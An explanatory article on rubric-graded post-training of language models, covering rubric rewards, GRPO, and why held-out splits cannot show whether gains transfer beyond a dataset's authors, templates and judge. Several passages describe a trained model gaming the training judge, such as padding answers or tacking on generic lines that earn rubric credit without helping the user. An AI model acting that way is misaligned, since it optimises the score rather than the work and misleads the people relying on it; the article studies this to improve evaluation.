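# Measuring whether post-training gains on rubric-graded data generalise: held-out splits and external benchmarks

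## What is rubric-graded post-training, and what is a held-out split for?

Rubric-graded post-training improves a language model at tasks that have no answer key. Someone writes a list of criteria, or rubric, for each prompt, a second language model checks the first model's answers against it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often measure the improvement with a held-out split, a random share of the prompts that they set aside before training and use to score the model afterwards. The gain is the trained model's score minus the starting model's score on the same test, in percentage points. It is harder to determine whether a gain on such prompts carries over to work that the dataset's makers had no hand in (transfer).

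### From pretraining to rewards

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. This makes it good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through post-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

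Post-training is the set of steps that produce this change. It normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. Reinforcement learning comes later and works on whole answers. The model answers a prompt, some procedure assigns that answer a number (the reward), and the update makes answers with high rewards more likely and answers with low rewards less likely. This stage doesn't require anyone to write example answers, but it does require a way to score the model's answers, and the model can only learn what the scores reflect.

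Answers in mathematics and code are easy to score because a program can compare the final result with a known answer or run a set of tests. Most professional work can't be checked this way because it has no single correct answer. Two good letters to a worried patient, for example, may not share a sentence. Developers can instead train a reward model on human choices between pairs of answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models need a great many comparisons and tend to overfit both surface features, such as length and formatting, and the biases of the people choosing, so they propose using a rubric instead.

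A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring one answer to one prompt. The language model that decides whether the answer meets each criterion is called the judge. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of a rubric to educational measurement in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They call a rubric "atomic" when every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition, so the judge decides only whether an answer does something, not how well.

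According to the survey, rubrics for language models were mainly evaluation tools until about 2023. Lambert writes that their use in training grew in late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted something nearly as checkable as a maths answer for prompts that had none. Gunjal and colleagues cite concurrent work on checklists, but their own paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, explains the reward formula clearly. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in the method doing well.

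### One prompt, five criteria

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour's dog bit my hand an hour ago and it bled a bit. What should I do?" A nurse who writes training data might write the five criteria in the table below, with weights that add up to 20. The model being trained then writes answers. Answer A is 90 words long and tells the user to wash the bite and go to a clinic today. Answer B is 240 words long and also covers rabies and tetanus. The judge checks each answer against each criterion and marks it as met or not met.

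| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to wash the wound with soap and running water | 5 | met | met |
| Advises seeing a clinician the same day | 5 | met | met |
| Tells the user to find out whether the dog has had a rabies vaccination | 4 | not met | met |
| Raises the user's own tetanus vaccination | 4 | not met | met |
| Stays under 150 words | 2 | met | not met |

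The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the weights. Answer A earns 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 out of 20, a reward of 0.60. Answer B earns 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 = 18 out of 20, or 0.90. In symbols, with $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by the total puts prompts with seven criteria and prompts with twenty on the same scale from 0 to 1. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the formula also covers the maths case, where a rubric with the single criterion "the final answer matches the key" gives a reward of 1 or 0.

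The reward depends only on the criteria in the table. If Answer B also recommended a wrong dose of an antibiotic, it would still earn 0.90, because no criterion mentions doses. Tone doesn't affect the reward either, nor does anything else the nurse didn't think of or didn't consider important enough to include. The judge also sometimes gives a wrong verdict, so the reward can be wrong even on the criteria that are in the table.

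Gunjal and colleagues, for example, had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. Each criterion was weighted by category: 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased the pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. GPT-4o mini was the judge. In one variant, the judge sees the whole rubric at once and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. This variant did best overall in their experiments, but its ratings don't show which criteria an answer lost points on.

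Some criteria are also much easier to check than others. Lambert reprints a rubric for a museum curator's request for five mysterious artefacts. It requires the response to include exactly five, which anyone can count, and to convey a sense of intrigue. The rubric labels both criteria hard rules, which is a little odd because intrigue is a matter of judgement.

Gunjal and colleagues trained their model on these rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, 16 in their runs, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group of four answers to the dog-bite prompt earns 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The average is 0.60 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.19. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard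 deviation, giving roughly +1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. The update then makes the 0.90 answer more likely and the two weakest answers less likely. It does not reinforce or discourage the 0.60 answer, though it would have reinforced the same answer in a weaker group. If all four answers had earned 0.60, the prompt would have provided no training signal. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) notes that the signal vanishes when the sampled answers are alike.

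### The random split and its guarantee

The average training reward usually rises after some thousands of prompts. That alone is weak evidence of improvement, because the model may have learned the particular prompts. In the extreme case, a model could store one good answer for every training prompt and earn a reward near 1 on all of them, yet be no better than before on an unseen prompt about a dog bite. The standard protection in machine learning is to split the data into a training part and a test part, allow anything on the training part, and compare models on the test part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the field's "one simple trick". Raschka, in *Model evaluation, model selection, and algorithm selection in machine learning*, also recommends testing on unseen data because a model may simply memorise its training data.

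Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts with rubrics, draws 500 at random and keeps them out of training. The model's average score on the 500 is then an unbiased estimate of its score on new prompts from the same process. "Unbiased" means that over many repetitions of the random draw, the estimates would average out at the true value. Any one estimate is still noisy. If scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average is 0.25/√500, or about 1.1 percentage points, so the true score will usually lie within about two points of the estimate. This holds for any model, regardless of its size or how opaque its training was.

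The guarantee holds only if the held-out prompts were drawn at random and nobody has used them to make a decision about the model. A developer can break the second condition without noticing by saving the model every fifty steps, scoring each saved version on the 500 prompts and shipping the best one, so that part of its score is luck. The same problem arises when a developer uses scores on these prompts to choose a learning rate or decide which of two datasets to train on. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that such repeated reuse can easily lead to overfitting to the held-out set, and they offer an algorithm that allows many reuses while provably avoiding the problem.

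Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a worst case for choosing models by their held-out scores. A developer generates many models that answer yes-or-no questions by coin flip, keeps those that beat 50% on the held-out set, and combines their answers by majority vote. The vote scores well above 50% on that set but averages 50% on new questions. For $k$ models and $n$ held-out examples, the possible error grows like √(log k / n) if the developer fixed the models in advance, and like √(k/n) if each choice may depend on earlier scores. Ignoring constants, the second is nearly five times the first for a hundred models.

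Reusing a test set has done less harm in practice than it could in the worst case. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that the field had reused for years, every model scored lower on the new set, but the models that had done better on the old set still did better on the new one. A simple precaution is to split the data three ways, with one part for training, one for making choices, and one left unused until the end.

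Gunjal and colleagues ran one experiment with a held-out split of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They set aside 1,000 conversations and drew 3,500 training prompts from the rest. On the held-out 1,000, a model trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, while a model trained on a judge's plain ratings, given without a rubric, scored 23.9%. Memorised answers are a poor explanation for this eleven-point difference, because neither model had trained on the held-out prompts. However, the rubrics for both sets come from the same project, so the split tests only whether the gains generalise to new prompts from that project.

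### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Statisticians describe "the same process" with a probability distribution, a rule for how often each possible example turns up. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives the usual definition, in which a test is in-distribution if its examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and out-of-distribution otherwise. For rubric-graded data, an example is a prompt together with its rubric, and the distribution depends on things such as who writes for the dataset's makers, which task templates they hand out and how they like to word criteria. A random split makes the held-out part in-distribution by construction, so it is called an in-distribution holdout, or holdout for short. It is a further assumption that the model's later use will look like the training data, and *A Brief Introduction to Causal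 Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) identifies this as the key assumption of the whole scheme.

How a dataset is split determines which distribution the test set samples, as two old handwriting datasets show. Around 1960, Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs received 1,800 scanned characters from 50 writers and made what Hardt and Recht think may be the first train/test split. He put 40 writers in the training set and 10 in the test set, so his error rate of about 60% measured how well the system read handwriting from new writers. If he had shuffled the characters instead, nearly every writer would have appeared in both sets, and the error rate would have measured performance on familiar writers, which is probably an easier task. The source data for MNIST, the best-known set of handwritten digits, had Census Bureau employees in the training set and high-school students in the test set. MNIST's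 makers mixed the two groups and split the data again, which turned an out-of-distribution test into an in-distribution one.

The terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" are hard to apply to language models, because pretraining covers so much text that hardly any prompt is wholly unlike all of it. To get a clear case, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) had to train a small model from scratch on generated children's stories without typing errors, then add typing errors to the stories. Post-training studies have a related problem when they combine several training corpora with other people's benchmarks, because no held-out split matches the training data. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) sorts its mathematics benchmarks into the two classes by how post-trained models' scores on them had responded to training, but acknowledges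 that these labels do not establish which distribution a benchmark belongs to.

The workable convention is to apply "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" relative to the post-training dataset. A holdout is then in-distribution regardless of what the model saw in pretraining. An external benchmark is a test whose tasks and grading other people made separately from the training dataset. It is out-of-distribution to some degree, which can be small. A test on animal bites written by another team of nurses would be close to the dataset in the example, while a set of tax questions would be far from it.

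## Why can a held-out split not show whether a gain transfers?

A held-out split can't show transfer because its prompts come from the same authors and templates as the training prompts, and the same judge grades the responses. A model can score higher on the split by getting better at the work, or by fitting those authors' habits, the templates' format or the judge's errors. The score rises either way, so a developer who sees only the score can't tell why it rose.

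Suppose thirty nurses wrote 10,000 medical prompts with rubrics. They followed similar guidelines, so two-thirds of the rubrics include a criterion about when to seek emergency care. Their template has the user describe an injury and ask what to do, and the judge gives credit for any mention of tetanus, even if the answer says nothing useful about it. A model trained on this dataset can learn to end every answer with a line about emergency care, arrange every answer around a single injury, and use medical terms without explaining them. These habits raise the score in training and again on 500 held-out prompts, which share the same guidelines, template and judge. They would not help with a question about a tax return that one accountant wrote and another marked.

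### Where the argument comes from

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, makes this argument in a post about ComplexConstraints, its training set of 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. It trained a model on 90% of the prompts and held out the rest, but warned that such a holdout "cannot detect" gains that stay within the training distribution, because the two parts have the same authors, task templates and judge. In an earlier post about software agents, it pointed out that a model that has overfitted to its training environment can still score well on the holdout.

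In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), also from Surge AI, trained an agent on 363 office tasks and held out 40 more. Programs graded the tasks by inspecting the files the agent produced, so there was no language-model judge to exploit. But an agent could still fit the tools' input formats, the way the grading programs read files, or the task templates. Mehta and colleagues call the holdout a "pipeline check" that cannot by itself establish transfer.

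Surge AI has a commercial interest here, since it reports gains on external benchmarks for both datasets and benefits if readers take them seriously. But the argument doesn't depend on Surge AI's results, and other researchers made a more general version of it years earlier. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that have equally good held-out scores but can behave very differently elsewhere. A held-out test gives a guarantee about average scores, but not about how the model gets its answers.

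D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where relying on the wrong feature improves performance on the data. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. A random split puts inked lesions in both parts, so a model that uses the ink does better on the held-out images than one that ignores it. Rubric-graded training can go wrong in both ways. If the judge overrates long answers, a model that pads its answers will beat an equally good one that doesn't. If padding and real coverage score about the same, which of them the model learns may depend on chance.

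Chance in training can make models that score alike on a held-out split differ widely on other data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the dataset's development set. They also tested the models on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

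Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a similar spread in a more controlled setting. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The median model reached 89% accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the models stayed within the range that Yang and Park count as no generalisation. Held-out accuracy correlated with mixed-group accuracy at 0.51, but models that never generalised had fitted the original task as well as those that did. These results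 show that similar held-out scores can go with very different transfer, but they come from toy models on a task with exact answers and no rubrics, so they don't show how large the difference is on rubric-graded data.

### Two models with the same gain

It helps to write the holdout gain as a sum:

$$G_{\text{holdout}} = S + A + T + J$$

Here $S$ is skill, the improvement that would also appear on a test with other authors, other templates and another judge. $A$, $T$ and $J$ are the model's gains from fitting, respectively, the authors, the templates and the training judge, whose verdicts supplied the reward. The pipeline-specific gain is $A + T + J$.

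Suppose two models each gain 15 points on the holdout. Model X gained 12 points from skill and 1 each from fitting the authors, the templates and the judge. Model Y gained 3 from skill, 4 from fitting the authors, 3 from fitting the templates and 5 from fitting the judge. The table below shows what each would gain on four tests, assuming all four are equally hard and use the same scale.

| Test | What it has in common with the training data | Gain of Model X | Gain of Model Y |
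|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | authors, templates, judge | 15 | 15 |
| Same kind of prompts, scored by independent experts | authors, templates | 14 | 10 |
| New authors and templates, same judge | judge | 13 | 8 |
| New authors, templates and judge | none of the three | 12 | 3 |

A developer with only a holdout sees only the top row, where both models show the same gain. On the bottom row, Model X gains four times as much as Model Y. The developer has one equation with four unknowns, and each test that changes one of the features adds an equation. For instance, replacing only the judge would reveal $J$, which is 15 − 14 = 1 for Model X and 15 − 10 = 5 for Model Y.

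Adding the effects up is a simplification, because they can depend on one another. Suppose the template asks for a summary at the top, and the judge gives too much credit for points that appear in a summary. Writing summaries might then add 3 points, but only when this template and this judge are used together. Replacing either one would remove all 3 points, so a developer who tested each replacement separately and added the two losses would count 6 points instead of 3. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which deals with benchmarks scored by language models, uses a fuller model with terms for the system under test, the test item, the judge and their combinations.

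Treating skill as a single number is also a simplification. A model may get much better at advice on injuries, a little better at advice on medication and no better at advice on tax, so $S$ depends on which other work the developer has in mind.

### Why a larger holdout doesn't help

A developer who doubts the 15 points might hold out more prompts. Suppose scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 0.25 both before and after training, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5. Both versions of the model answer the same prompts, so the developer can calculate the standard error from the per-prompt differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons generally, because they give tighter estimates without extra work. Here the differences also have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the standard error of the gain is 1.1 points on 500 prompts,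 the same as for a single average score, and 0.35 points on 5,000.

Two standard errors either side of 15 give a range of 12.8 to 17.2 on the smaller holdout and 14.3 to 15.7 on the larger one. Both ranges are for $S + A + T + J$ and are the same for Model X and Model Y. The larger holdout may improve precision by less than this if the prompts come in related groups, such as several variations on one scenario. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for such groups can make a standard error more than three times as large.

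Economists call what remains an identification problem, which persists however large the sample gets. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes it from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, and traces the distinction to a 1949 article by Tjalling Koopmans. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), Manski gives two remedies for such problems: stronger assumptions, or a new sampling process that yields a different kind of data. For a holdout, the stronger assumption would be that $A$, $T$ and $J$ are all zero, and the new sampling process would be a test that other people built.

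The judge is a good example because a developer can replace it without collecting new prompts. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good*, adding test items does not reduce the error from a judge scoring some systems more generously than others; only adding judges does.

Weaker assumptions give a range instead of a single figure. If none of the four terms is negative, a holdout gain of 15 means the skill term is between 0 and 15. That range is very wide, and even this assumption can fail, because training sometimes makes a model worse at other work. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that after 100 steps of post-training on mathematics, a model gained 1.74 points within the training domain and lost 0.31 points outside it.

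### When a holdout gain overstates

Whether a holdout gain is overstated depends on what the developer claims. For both models, it is accurate to say "The model gained 15 points on held-out prompts from our dataset." A developer who says "The model is 15 points better at medical advice" is using the same number to estimate improvement on other people's prompts. That estimate is too high by $A + T + J$, which is 3 points for Model X and 12 for Model Y.

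Manski uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for extending a result by relying on untenable assumptions. That may be a harsh description of what the developer of Model X did, since the claim is off by only 3 points, but the developer cannot know from a holdout alone that the claim is nearly right.

The holdout gain can also understate the improvement. This happens, for example, when training teaches a model to explain things more clearly but the judge wrongly fails some of the clearer explanations, which makes $J$ negative.

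### When the real tasks match the training tasks

A firm might reply that it only cares about its own kind of work. For example, a chain of clinics might run an advice line and have its own nurses build the dataset from patients' messages and write rubrics that follow the clinics' protocols. Next month's patients will send similar messages, so the holdout resembles the job more closely than a public benchmark would, and the clinics should give it more weight. If nearly every message describes an injury, a model that has fitted the injury template has improved at what the clinics need. Fitting the nurses' preferences is also an improvement, provided the clinics want answers that follow them.

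I think this reply is right about authors and templates.

Even critics of held-out testing accept that it can be useful. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) object that machine-learning researchers rely on such tests without asking whether the future will resemble the past. But they also quote the statistician David Cox, who said a black-box approach may be preferable when new cases closely resemble the data. Cox thought prediction becomes "more and more tentative" when conditions are quite different.

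The reply doesn't apply to the judge's errors. Patients read the answers themselves, and credit from a language model doesn't make an answer that mentions tetanus without explaining it any more useful to them. So on the clinics' own messages, Model X is worth 14 points and Model Y is worth 10, as in the second row of the table. The clinics could estimate the difference by asking clinicians who had no part in the dataset to score a sample of held-out answers.

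The prompts in the dataset must also match what users actually ask, and continue to match it over time. A firm that buys its prompts has a weaker case that a gain will transfer if the seller's writers invented them. Even a dataset of real messages can become outdated, since the clinics may start treating children or open a branch in a country where rabies is common. A holdout from last year's messages gives little evidence of how the model would handle either change.

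### What a holdout can show

A holdout is still good at detecting a failed training run. If the learning rate was too high, or a bug gave the model the wrong rewards, the holdout gain will probably be near zero or negative. A holdout also shows when the model has memorised the training prompts, for example if the average score rises by 30 points on those prompts but by only 2 on the holdout.

These checks don't need many prompts. A score near 50% on 40 pass-or-fail tasks, the size of the holdout that Mehta and colleagues used, has a standard error of about 8 points. That is usually precise enough to tell a large improvement from none, but not to compare two good models.

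A low holdout gain is also more informative about transfer than a high one. If none of the four terms is negative, skill can't exceed the holdout gain, so a model that gains 2 points on new prompts from its own dataset has at most 2 points of skill on that scale. A developer can use the holdout to reject weak runs and run the external benchmarks only on the rest.

Developers can also read the held-out answers, which may reveal a judge effect that isn't visible in the score. Surge AI compared answers from before and after training on ComplexConstraints, looking for answers that claim to meet a criterion without doing so and for padding that exploits a judge's preference for length. It found no systematic decline in quality but gives no figures for this check.

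## What can a model learn from shared authors and templates?

A model can learn to recognise who wrote a prompt and to depend on the few templates that a dataset's prompts follow. Researchers have measured both effects by keeping some authors or templates out of training and comparing the results with those from a random split. Most of the clean measurements come from tasks with fixed answers, so they show that the effects exist but not how large they are on rubric-graded data.

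### Recognising the author

Around 1960, Bledsoe split his handwritten characters by writer. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) proposed the same precaution for datasets of written sentences: an author-disjoint test, in which nobody who wrote test examples also wrote training examples. They fine-tuned BERT on three datasets written by paid crowdworkers: MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which are multiple-choice tests of science and everyday knowledge respectively.

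| | MNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Authors | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Accuracy without the author's ID | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with the author's ID | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Change when the test authors are new, in points (five trials) | −4.6 to +2.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

For the comparison in the middle rows, Geva and colleagues added a code to every example identifying its author. The code contains no information about science or grammar, so it can only help a model that has learned the author's habits. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the rise on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

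A model doesn't normally receive such a code, but it can often identify the author from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise examples written by each dataset's five most productive authors. On CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. On OpenBookQA, it scored 0.80 for one person who had written 24% of the dataset. Its scores on MNLI were below 0.5.

The bottom row of the table shows the author-disjoint test. In each trial, Geva and colleagues held out all the examples by five less productive authors and compared accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell in every trial. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, because the trial with the 23-point drop had only about 44 test questions and its result varied considerably between runs. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

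A drop like this could also occur because the new authors write harder questions. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues held out one productive author at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that author's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. If the questions were only harder, adding a few to training should make little difference. On both question-answering datasets, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all five authors, which suggests that the drop came from the authors' habits. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI was less affected because it is large and its examples are spread more evenly across authors.

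In rubric-graded data, the same person often writes both the prompt and the criteria, so a model could learn a similar link between an author's prompts and criteria. Suppose one of the thirty nurses always opens with the patient's age and always includes a criterion about when to call back. A model could learn to say when to call back whenever a prompt opens with an age. Thirty nurses for 10,000 prompts is one author per 333 examples, within the range of one per 100 to 1,000 that Geva and colleagues describe as usual. But their accuracy figures are for BERT picking from fixed answers, and a current model that writes long answers may rely on patterns in its authors' writing more or less than BERT did.

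### Learning the template

The best-known evidence on templates comes from IFEval, a benchmark of precise instruction following. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with constraints such as a maximum number of sentences, and a short program checks whether the answer obeys them. All the constraints come from 25 templates with blanks for numbers or words. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

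In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had overfitted to those 25 templates. They built IFBench, a set of 300 test prompts that combine 58 new constraint types with unreleased prompts from real chatbot users. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, scored below 50%.

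That difference is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging constraints. A model could do worse on IFBench because its constraints are harder, just as it can do worse on one author's questions because that author writes harder ones.

They also wrote another 29 constraint types for training, called IFTrain, and trained models on these together with IFEval's 25. None of the 54 appears in IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. (The 44.6% comes from the paper's tables; its introduction gives 45.9%.) The gain was 11.1 points on the familiar templates and 19.1 on the unfamiliar ones, so practice on some templates clearly helped with others. But the model started much closer to the maximum on IFEval, where it gained 59% of the points still available, compared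 with 26% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the training data and kept the test fixed, which removes the problem of unequal difficulty. When they added more of IFEval's templates to the 29 new ones, the IFEval score rose and the IFBench score changed less. In another experiment they trained and tested on the same templates but changed the numbers, for example training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. The model did consistently worse than one trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well as that second model or better. So part of what a model learns from a template can be specific to the values used to fill it in.

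How well training generalised also depended on the kind of constraint. Leaving all length or keyword constraints out of training lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out those on upper and lower case or on format made almost no difference.

Some of the gain on IFEval may be unrelated to its templates. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics problems alone. The models' average success rates rose by 6.5 and 7.9 points on IFEval and by 3.2 and 1.6 points on IFBench. A larger gain on IFEval than on IFBench therefore does not prove that a model has fitted IFEval's templates in post-training.

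Scores on IFBench have risen a long way since its release. In May 2026 Ai2, the institute that built it, reported 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20 and 54.3% to 58.6% for three Claude models, including one that ranked near the top on general ability. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists Grok 4.3 first, at 83.3%. But the constraint types and checking programs are public, so developers may have trained on similar constraints. A high score is therefore weaker evidence now than at release that a model can handle constraint types it wasn't trained on.

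### Regularities in the criteria

Rubrics also have recurring wording. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a criterion's text alone can predict the judge's verdict. They had four models answer the conversations in HealthBench, and a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, marked each criterion as met or not met. They then trained a classifier on 80% of the criteria and their verdicts and tested it on the rest. The classifier's input did not include the conversation or the answer.

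The classifier's balanced accuracy on the held-out criteria was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on met criteria and accuracy on unmet ones, so always guessing the more common verdict scores 0.50. Bagaria and colleagues also trained the classifier on either the main HealthBench set or a harder one, HealthBench Hard, and tested it on the other. They report only that accuracy stayed above 0.50 in both directions, a much weaker claim, since 0.55 would satisfy it. Both sets come from the same project, so this test doesn't show how well the classifier would do on criteria from an unrelated group of authors.

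The classifier may mostly have learned which criteria are hard. Answers fail a criterion that demands an exact dose more often than one that asks for general advice, and it isn't a flaw for a judge's verdicts to reflect that. But Bagaria and colleagues also found signs that the judge's verdicts depended too little on what the answers said. For each of 493 criteria, they had a language model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge got both verdicts right for only 37.7% of the pairs. Some of the answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, and a stronger judge might do better.

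A model in training isn't normally shown the criteria, so it can't copy this classifier. It gets only the rewards for its answers, and the most likely shortcut is a habit that satisfies generic criteria repeated across many prompts, such as ending with the line about emergency care in the nurses' example.

### Holding out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a study from a different field, Fomin (2026) measures what happens when everything about the source of the test data changes at once. He collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all, and trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart from a language model's internal activations. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one.

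AUC was 0.997 on held-out test sets from the same datasets as the training prompts. It was 0.912 when Fomin trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. On six datasets with official test sets, the accuracy gap between the two methods ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard methods of making classifiers less dependent on their source datasets, and none closed the gap.

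This is only an analogy for rubric-graded training. Six of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain none, so a classifier can often get the label right by recognising the dataset. The source of a rubric-graded prompt doesn't determine the reward for an answer in this way. The gap persisted on datasets that mix the two kinds, so single-class datasets don't explain all of it. But his classifiers only assign one of two labels, while a model in rubric-graded training writes answers that a judge scores. Leaving out a dataset also removes a type of attack along with its authors and format, and a new type of attack may just be harder to detect.

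### Splitting by author or by template

Holding out whole authors or whole template families partly fixes the problem in a rubric-graded dataset. Suppose four nurses each write one prompt for each of three template families, for a total of 12 prompts.

| Author | Injury | Medication | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Chloe | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Dev | 10 | 11 | 12 |

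A random draw of three might hold out prompts 2, 7 and 12, which leaves prompts from all four nurses and all three families in training. Only 4 of the 220 possible draws would hold out everything by one nurse, so a random split almost never tests the model on a new author.

For an author-disjoint split, the developer draws a nurse at random instead of a prompt. If the developer draws Dev, prompts 10, 11 and 12 form the test set and the other nine go into training. For a template-disjoint split, the developer might hold out the test-results family, prompts 3, 6, 9 and 12, and train on the other eight. Templates that differ only in a number or a name belong in one family, so that near-copies don't end up in both training and test sets.

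A developer can hold out authors and template families at the same time, but this leaves fewer prompts to train and test on. With Dev and the test-results family both held out, only prompt 12 has both a new author and a new template. The developer can train on prompts 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 but has to discard the other five from this comparison, because each shares an author or a template with prompt 12. On a larger dataset, holding out a fifth of the authors and a fifth of the families leaves 64% of the prompts for training and 4% for the test.

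A developer can get a random holdout and an author-disjoint test from a single training run. In the toy dataset, the developer sets aside Dev's three prompts, draws three more at random from the other nurses' prompts, say prompts 2, 4 and 9, and trains on the remaining six. Both tests use the same trained model, so chance differences between training runs can't affect the comparison.

In the earlier example, 4 of the 15 points Model Y gained came from fitting the authors and 3 from fitting the templates. If the prompts are equally hard, it would gain 15 points on the random holdout, 11 on prompts by new authors and 12 on new templates by familiar authors.

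In practice the prompts won't be equally hard. To check whether difficulty explains a smaller gain on the held-out author's prompts, the developer can move a few of them into training, as Geva and colleagues did. If the gain on that author's remaining prompts then rises sharply, the model hadn't previously learned the author's habits.

The number of held-out authors also limits precision. Holding out three of the thirty nurses gives about 1,000 test prompts. If the gain varies from nurse to nurse with a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error from the choice of nurses is 6/√3, or about 3.5 points, and more prompts from the same three would not reduce it. Model Y's 4-point author effect would then be hard to detect. Holding out ten nurses would lower the standard error to 1.9 points but remove a third of the training data.

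### What the test still shares

| How the developer splits | What is new in the test | What the test still shares with training |
|---|---|---|
| At random | prompts | authors, templates, guidelines, rubric conventions, judge |
| By author | prompts, authors | templates, guidelines, rubric conventions, judge |
| By template family | prompts, templates | authors, guidelines, rubric conventions, judge |
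| By both | prompts, authors, templates | guidelines, rubric conventions, judge |

Dev followed the same guidelines as the other three nurses, and the same reviewers may have corrected his rubrics to match theirs. He probably also gave his criteria similar weights. Only a test that other people built can replace the guidelines, the reviewers and the weighting.

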